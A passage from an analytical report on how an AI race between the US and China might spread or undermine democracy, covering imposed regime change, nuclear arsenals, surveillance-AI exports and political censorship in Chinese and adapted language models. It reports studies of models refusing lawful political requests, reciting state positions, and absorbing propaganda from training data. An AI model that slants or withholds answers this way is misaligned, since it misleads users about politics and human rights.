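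AI could affect these forces in opposite directions. A winner whose lead kept growing would not have to relax its pressure, so a wave might last longer than the one after 1918. But autocrats who use AI for policing could learn to stop protests sooner.

Gunitsky also suggests that a winner will use force when it faces few constraints but feels threatened. After 1991 the United States faced few constraints and few threats, so it had little reason to impose governments on others. After the attacks of September 2001 it felt threatened and was still largely unconstrained, and it invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. A country with a decisive strategic advantage in AI could be in the same position, because nobody could stop it and it might still fear that its rival was secretly building a superintelligence.

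### Does imposed regime change work?

Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which one state removed another's leader by force or threat and left the country formally independent. On average, these countries became little more democratic than similar countries that had kept their leaders. A Harvard Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, adds that democracies were no better than autocracies at producing democratic change, nor was the United States better than other democracies.

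Governments do not choose their targets at random, so comparing those targets with similar countries matters. When Downes and Monten matched each target with countries of similar wealth, diversity and political history, they found much weaker evidence that interveners who sponsor elections and build institutions succeed than they did from a simple count. Institution-building helped mainly in countries that already had a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some experience of representative government.

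Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, thinks the definition leaves out too much. It excludes Bosnia, where foreign forces helped to end a civil war, and El Salvador, where the United States pressed an ally to liberalise without removing its leader. Counting these cases might make intervention look better. But the definition also excludes failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola, and counting those would make intervention look worse.

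Regime change has the worst results when the intervener removes the leader but leaves the rest of the political system in place. The American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 both led to dictatorships. In *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay on the history site Bunk, Downes reports that more than 40% of countries have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change. Supporters of the old government may fight on, or the new rulers may provoke a revolt by reversing popular policies. Some of these countries would have had civil wars anyway, but Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, concludes that regime change itself raises the risk. It also doesn't make later conflict between the intervener and the target less likely, and Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that it harms their relations more often than it improves them.

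In the recent war in Iran, the United States had the world's best AI and faced an enemy without nuclear weapons, but it could not turn the death of Iran's leader into a change of regime. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, 28 February 2026 (John Quincy Adams Society, 2026). Conditions for regime change looked promising, since the currency had collapsed and the largest protests since 1979 had reached more than 200 cities, according to The SAIS Observer's *Levers of Power* (2026). President Trump urged Iranians to take control of their country. The Washington Institute's *Trump Told Iranians to Keep Protesting. Then He Abandoned Their Cause* judges that the war left ordinary people worse off.

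### Germany, Japan and Iraq

West Germany and Japan are the best examples of imposed democracy. Both had industrial economies and little ethnic diversity. Germany had been a democracy from 1919 to 1933, and elected parties had led governments in Japan in the 1920s. Both countries had surrendered completely. The Allies disbanded their armies, put their leaders on trial and supervised the writing of new constitutions. American officials drafted most of Japan's in about a week. Fear of the Soviet Union then gave both countries a reason to stay close to the United States.

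East Germany had the same history as West Germany and had lost the same war, but the Soviet Union occupied it and it became a communist dictatorship. Favourable conditions therefore produced democracy only where the winner also wanted it.

The United States did want elections in Iraq, and held them. It also had about 150,000 troops there for 25 million people, slightly more per head than the about 350,000 it had in Japan at the end of 1945. But Iraq was poorer, had little experience of democracy and was divided between Sunni Arabs, Shia Arabs and Kurds. In May 2003 the occupation authorities dissolved the army and barred senior members of the ruling Ba'ath Party from public jobs. Many of the dismissed soldiers joined the revolt. At least 100,000 civilians and about 4,500 American troops died in the war. A decade later, Iraq was barely more democratic than it had been under Saddam Hussein,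 according to the Belfer Center brief.

### Why nobody occupies China in the AI scenarios

Occupying China with as many soldiers per resident as the postwar occupation of Japan would take about seven million soldiers, and the United States has about 1.3 million on active duty. China's nuclear weapons also make an invasion almost unthinkable. *AI 2027* describes a bloodless coup supported by drones instead of an invasion, and RAND's "The New '90s" leaves the Communist Party in office.

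The occupiers of Germany and Japan did more than the soldiers' work that robots might one day do. They decided which officials could keep their jobs, rewrote school textbooks, brought in food and stayed for years while new parties formed. A coup or a treaty does none of this. Without an occupation, an American victory would look more like the cases in which the intervener did little more than remove the leader, which had the worst record.

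China meets some of the conditions that helped democracy take hold in Germany and Japan after 1945. It is far richer than either country was then, and more than nine in ten of its people are Han Chinese. But it has much less experience of representative government than they had. The parliament that Chinese voters chose in 1912–13 lasted less than a year before President Yuan Shikai dissolved it. The same conditions might also help a democracy that Chinese people created themselves, though Downes and Monten did not study that case.

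Some Americans have begun to plan for the fall of the Chinese Communist Party. Yu (2025), in *China after Communism*, a collection from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, calls a sudden collapse "not entirely unthinkable". The collection proposes that American special forces support provisional authorities, and suggests ways to disable suspected biological weapons laboratories. It also discusses a truth commission and a constitutional convention. One chapter recommends a smaller army and would disband the units most involved in repression, though Iraq shows the danger of doing so. The party has about 100 million members, and a new government that shut them out would make many enemies with administrative experience. The plan also depends on Chinese authorities welcoming foreign soldiers, which seems unlikely in a country where schools teach the history of foreign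 invasion.

Losing the AI race might instead lead China to emulate American democracy, if Chinese people concluded that democracy was why America won. They could also conclude that America won because it had better chips. The two world wars discredited the losers' governments by killing millions of their citizens. Falling behind in AI would give people much less reason to blame their system of government.

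### An outpaced United States

The research on imposing democracy provides little evidence about how a foreign power might end a democracy. A Chinese occupation of the United States is as implausible as an American occupation of China. American democracy is also less likely to collapse from within because the country is wealthy and has long experience of elections. No democracy that rich collapsed in Przeworski and Limongi's data.

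The 1930s are a closer precedent. The Depression ruined the American system's reputation abroad and put about a quarter of workers out of a job, but the country kept its constitution. Voters replaced the president, and Congress changed economic policy. Voters did something similar on a smaller scale in November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Cole (2026) reports in *Iran achieved regime change in America* that Trump admitted the Iran war was part of the reason. A democracy can punish the people responsible for a failure without changing its form of government, which makes defeat less dangerous to it.

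The Lowy Institute's *China and the sleeping giant theory of American power* suggests that China's rise could force the United States to renew its democracy. The launch of the first Soviet satellite in 1957 led Congress to spend much more on science and education. Fear can also do harm. After Japan attacked in 1941, the US government imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, though it still held every election on time.

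Weaker democracies elsewhere might suffer more. Gunitsky thinks a sudden fall in American power would threaten democracy around the world, and he expects more countries would turn to centralised rule if China's rise became abrupt. China has so far preferred trade to spreading its system, but he doubts this will last, judging by other rising powers. But China has not yet taken the opportunities it has. Hass (2026), of the Brookings Institution, noted in July that Beijing had not tried to fill the gap America left in the Persian Gulf during the Iran war.

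### A nuclear power in disorder

If either government did collapse, it would leave behind a nuclear arsenal. China has at least 600 warheads, and the United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile. In *The Bomb is Back*, Zhao (2026) warns that belief in China's nuclear restraint hides the dangers of its fast-growing arsenal.

*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects the few precedents. In April 1961, during a revolt by French generals in Algeria, France exploded a nuclear device at its test site there, possibly to keep the rebels from getting it. As the Soviet Union broke up, troops fired shots to hold back a crowd trying to reach a plane loaded with nuclear weapons. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. The book links this launch to radicals who wanted to speed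 up the nuclear programme, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* disputes this, citing Chinese histories in which leaders mainly feared that the radicals would delay the programme.

None of these crises ended in an unauthorised nuclear attack. The Soviet case is the most reassuring because the weapons were spread over several new countries, yet all of them were back in Russia by 1996. But returning them took a functioning Russian army, American money and four governments willing to cooperate. A civil war would be much more dangerous. Rival commanders might each hold some of the weapons, and a foreign government that sent troops to secure them could provoke a nuclear attack.

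The winner would have a strong reason to want its rival's government to survive. Deterrence depends on the rival having leaders whose orders the army obeys. The United States could not count on that if it had just brought down the Communist Party, and neither could China if it had wrecked the American government.

### Would superhuman AI change the odds?

Failed occupations might be a poor guide if AI could do what the occupiers could not. The Americans in Iraq struggled to keep the electricity on, and few of them spoke Arabic. A superintelligence could speak to every citizen in their own dialect, pay pensions the day after a coup and warn of a revolt before it began. It might even persuade the old regime's supporters to accept the new one.

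Some evidence supports the part about persuasion. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo. Their confidence in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But these people had agreed to take part and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. An official who expects to lose his job, or a soldier who expects a trial, has reasons to resist, and an argument may not remove them. In Chen and Yang's study, foreign news changed what Beijing students thought without making them more willing to protest.

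The evidence on administration is thinner, because nobody has governed a defeated country with AI. The closest evidence is Beraja and colleagues' finding that facial recognition reduced local unrest in China. It suggests that AI could help new governments survive their first years, unelected ones as much as elected ones, which would lower the risk of civil war that Downes describes.

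## Do political norms travel with exported AI?

The United States and China both already sell AI abroad. Norm export, the mildest kind of victory, could happen through equipment and models, through the technical standards that let products work together, or through law and diplomacy. The evidence is best for equipment and models, because researchers can count sales and test what a model will answer.

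### The trade in surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and similar systems from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese companies made 238 deals with 83 countries, and American companies made 211 with 57.

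China is a large exporter in general, so these counts alone prove little. The researchers compared surveillance AI with 16 groups of other advanced products, such as robots. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they found that China was no more likely than other exporters to sell a given country those other products. Its advantage in surveillance AI was 47 percentage points larger than its advantage in those products, and police contracts at home are one likely reason.

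Chinese companies were also about 22 points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, again compared with other advanced products. Chinese foreign aid did not explain this pattern, and American sales did not show it. Even so, mature democracies accounted for about half of China's deals.

The timing of purchases suggests that some governments wanted Chinese surveillance AI to help control unrest. In a year of unusually high unrest, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. The researchers found no similar rise in purchases of American surveillance AI or in purchases by mature democracies. Governments facing unrest also bought more Chinese weapons.

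Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI systems during unrest later held elections that were less fair. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the equipment caused this, since a ruler who is tightening control may buy cameras and harass opponents at the same time. American systems bought during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. Mature democracies that bought from China showed no clear decline. Among the less democratic countries, one of the 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter ones. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

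The buyer's politics therefore seem to matter more than the seller's. A 2019 survey by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, which Beraja and colleagues built on, found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, but Feldstein thought autocracies were more likely to abuse it. That year the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ugandan officials had read the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, with help from Huawei technicians. Huawei denied helping, and the newspaper found no evidence that Beijing was involved.

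Governments that want surveillance technology can also buy it outside China. Mexico and Hungary both bought Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, only three had published policies restricting sales of this kind. A Chinese victory in AI could still make repression cheaper and more effective, but the trade would continue after an American victory unless the US government restricted it.

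### What models refuse to answer

An exported language model comes with its developer's decisions about what to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek about 36%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it.

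In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names between requests. Chinese models refused about 62 percentage points more often when the activity was in China. Kimi, for example, gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not do so for a Chinese one. The models also refused more often when a request involved mobilising people, even in support of the government. They refused 24% of requests to express support for the government and 54% of requests to organise people in its support. Researchers have found the same pattern among Chinese social media censors, who tolerate some criticism but try to stop people from gathering.

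A Canadian activist might therefore hardly notice restrictions that a Chinese dissident in Canada would notice. But other tests found that Chinese models also distort answers about foreign politics. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a Slovak institute that studies Asia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics such as human rights, Kimi recited Chinese official positions in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

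On the ten most affected topics, Chinese positions replaced much of the answer in 24% of cases when the question was in English and 59% when it was in Mandarin. These figures are rough because the study asked each question once and had another AI model, Claude, score the answers. The study also reached the models through an intermediary, so some of the behaviour may come from the companies hosting them.

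American models are slanted too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures and found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. In a Stanford study from the same year, about 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models, and both Democrats and Republicans often perceived a left-wing slant. But no American law requires a chatbot to defend the ruling party, and users who dislike one company's model can choose another's.

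China can also influence American models without selling anything. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government. When asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, the resulting model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese speakers abroad could therefore absorb some of the Communist Party's views from an American product, even if China lost the race.

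### When others adapt the models

Chinese open-weight models are widely used as a base for other products. Alibaba's Qwen family was the basis of 39% of the adapted models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) counted about 440 million downloads of Qwen models by August 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of influence, though, because one company's computers may download the same model many times. One small model accounted for nearly a quarter of the Qwen downloads, and 19 Japanese adaptations of Chinese models had about 134,000 downloads combined.

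Ito and Takaguchi also tested whether political limits remain after a model is adapted. They asked four Japanese models based on Qwen 300 questions from a Chinese test of compliance with "socialist core values". Two never refused or hedged. The other two refused or hedged on 11% and 36% of the questions, and one of these two called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China". Chinese models averaged 41%, and Western ones 6%. Some questions were requests for help with spreading false information, so not every refusal was censorship.

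Results for distillation are just as mixed. *R1dacted* (2025) found that some of the smaller models DeepSeek had distilled from R1 also refused sensitive questions. But Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a model the American company CTGT distilled from DeepSeek's V4 Flash did not inherit the censorship. V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and the new model answered that there was. CTGT tested only this pair of models, and because it had designed the new one for financial work, the training answers may have contained little politics.

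Developers need both skill and a motive to remove the limits. Uganda's government and a local non-profit built Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages, on Qwen. When the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, tested it in Luganda, its answers described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics. They also defended the high pay of Uganda's members of parliament as a reflection of their hard work, though Qwen's own answers readily acknowledge the controversy. The slant on pay must therefore have come from the adaptation, not from Alibaba's original model. A government that adapts an open model, Chinese or American, can add its own propaganda to whatever the model already contains.

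### Technical standards

A standard can favour a political system if it builds surveillance into ordinary products. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were drafting standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Many developing countries turn the agency's standards into policy. But a proposal needs other members' support. Huawei's plan for a new internet protocol, which critics said would give governments more control over networks, met strong Western opposition and was not adopted.

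Developers set much of AI's technical standards outside formal standards bodies, by copying whatever is already popular. DeepSeek accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so customers can switch easily. Alibaba and Baidu have adopted the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's method for connecting models to outside tools and data. Chinese companies use these American conventions and still censor their models, so sharing a standard seems to do little to spread political values.

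An exporting country gains more power over a buyer that depends on its hardware than over one that only shares a format with it. A ministry whose software runs only on one country's chips may have to accept new conditions to get more chips. Its government might then change its other suppliers, share data or vote differently at the United Nations, without adopting the seller's ideas about government.

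### The Brussels effect

Rules can also spread because companies find it easier to follow one set everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012, after the European Union's influence on products sold far outside Europe. She gives five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- Its officials have the expertise and authority to enforce the rules.
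- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Making separate versions for other markets is difficult or expensive.

When Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Other governments passed similar laws, partly because companies that already followed the European rules had less reason to resist new ones.

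AI often doesn't meet the last condition, because a company can switch filters on or off by country, or keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with a new Llama model in 2024. The EU's AI Act still influences lawmakers elsewhere, but in November 2025 the European Commission weakened that example by proposing to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

Chinese censorship could spread through exported AI models even if nobody in Beijing planned it. China's content rules apply only inside the country, so a developer could legally train a freer model for foreigners, but training two models costs more than training one. Liu and colleagues point out that filters on a company's servers affect only its own service, while restrictions learned in training remain in the model's weights wherever they are used, unless someone removes them. Companies might therefore export China's rules to avoid the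 expense of a second model.

### Washington's packages and Beijing's organisation

In July 2025 the two governments announced rival plans. On 23 July President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, to sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. On 26 July China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation, common standards and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization alongside it.

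The American AI export programme attracted 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff to run it. Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had chosen its first 33 packages by 17 November, and that from 30 November companies could apply for help with particular foreign deals. It is too early to know how many sales will follow. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might simply approve deals companies would have made anyway.

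The same department is also restricting sales. Its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said when announcing the November rule on overseas data centres that it wanted the world to adopt American technology, but also wanted to keep sensitive technology from being misused. The rule requires licences for five additional countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A foreign government might reasonably wonder whether the chips it is encouraged to depend on will stay available.

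Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's AI organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Pakistan, Venezuela and Ethiopia, but also Brazil and Indonesia, two of the world's largest democracies, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The organisation is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", in a speech quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

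The organisation's stated aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", would commit a member to very little. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, an average of 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. For now, China's cheap models probably give it more influence than the organisation does. But an organisation based in Shanghai could later write standards or recommend suppliers, and the United States would have little say in either.

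Neither plan requires a country to change its political system. Amodei's entente strategy would reward countries for helping to promote democracy, but the United States has welcomed monarchies as customers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. If that policy continues, countries could adopt American technology after an American victory without introducing elections.

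### How the rivals have changed each other

Each superpower has adopted some of the other's methods while the race is still undecided. American export controls can cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In October 2025 China announced a similar rule for foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. After a truce with Washington, it suspended the rule for a year. The draft controls on AI technology that China published a year later also move it closer to the American approach.

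The United States has moved towards state direction of industry. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and that December Trump said the government would receive 25% of the proceeds from sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's American business, after China had kept out American social networks for years. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his standards of truth and "ideological neutrality".

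The resemblance is limited, because the US order on neutrality covers what the government buys, while China's content rules cover every chatbot offered to the public. American companies can also challenge the government in court, and voters can replace it. Some of the change also has American precedents, since the US government controlled exports to communist countries throughout the Cold War and directed much of the country's industry during the Second World War.

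The Chinese rule on rare earths looks most like direct imitation. In the other cases, both governments may have responded to the same fear of depending on a rival, which differs from the emulation of winners that Gunitsky describes. A long, close contest could make the United States more like China in its treatment of companies and foreign technology, even if no American admired the Communist Party. China has borrowed American methods of economic pressure and much of the culture of open-source software, but it shows much less sign of moving towards the freedoms that Americans hoped to export.

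### How other countries avoid choosing

Many governments are taking what they can from both sides. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment to reassure Washington, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The next year G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on the Chinese model Qwen. Kazakhstan announced a $2 billion deal for Nvidia chips in November 2025 and eight months later became a founding member of China's AI organisation.

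Other countries want their own models. Singapore began its SEA-LION family in 2023, and Malaysia launched ILMU in 2025. In December 2025, Vietnam passed a law emphasising national control over data, infrastructure and models. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* explains that the cheapest way to build such a model is to start from an open one such as Qwen or Llama. Singapore has adapted several open models, which makes it easier to replace one if its licence or politics become a problem. According to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South*, Southeast Asians have fewer qualms about Chinese AI than Westerners do, and some consider American AI just as bad.

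A country that adapts a foreign model is only partly independent, because it still needs chips to run the model, and the best ones come from American companies. It also needs engineers who can find and remove unwanted political behaviour. Singapore has such engineers, but many poorer countries have few.

Countries can avoid choosing between Chinese and American AI now because the two sides' models are close substitutes for most purposes, and some of the best are free to download. That would change if one side took a much larger lead, especially if it kept its strongest systems private. But if the leader asked only for money and loyalty, as both powers mostly do today, buyers could keep their existing forms of government.
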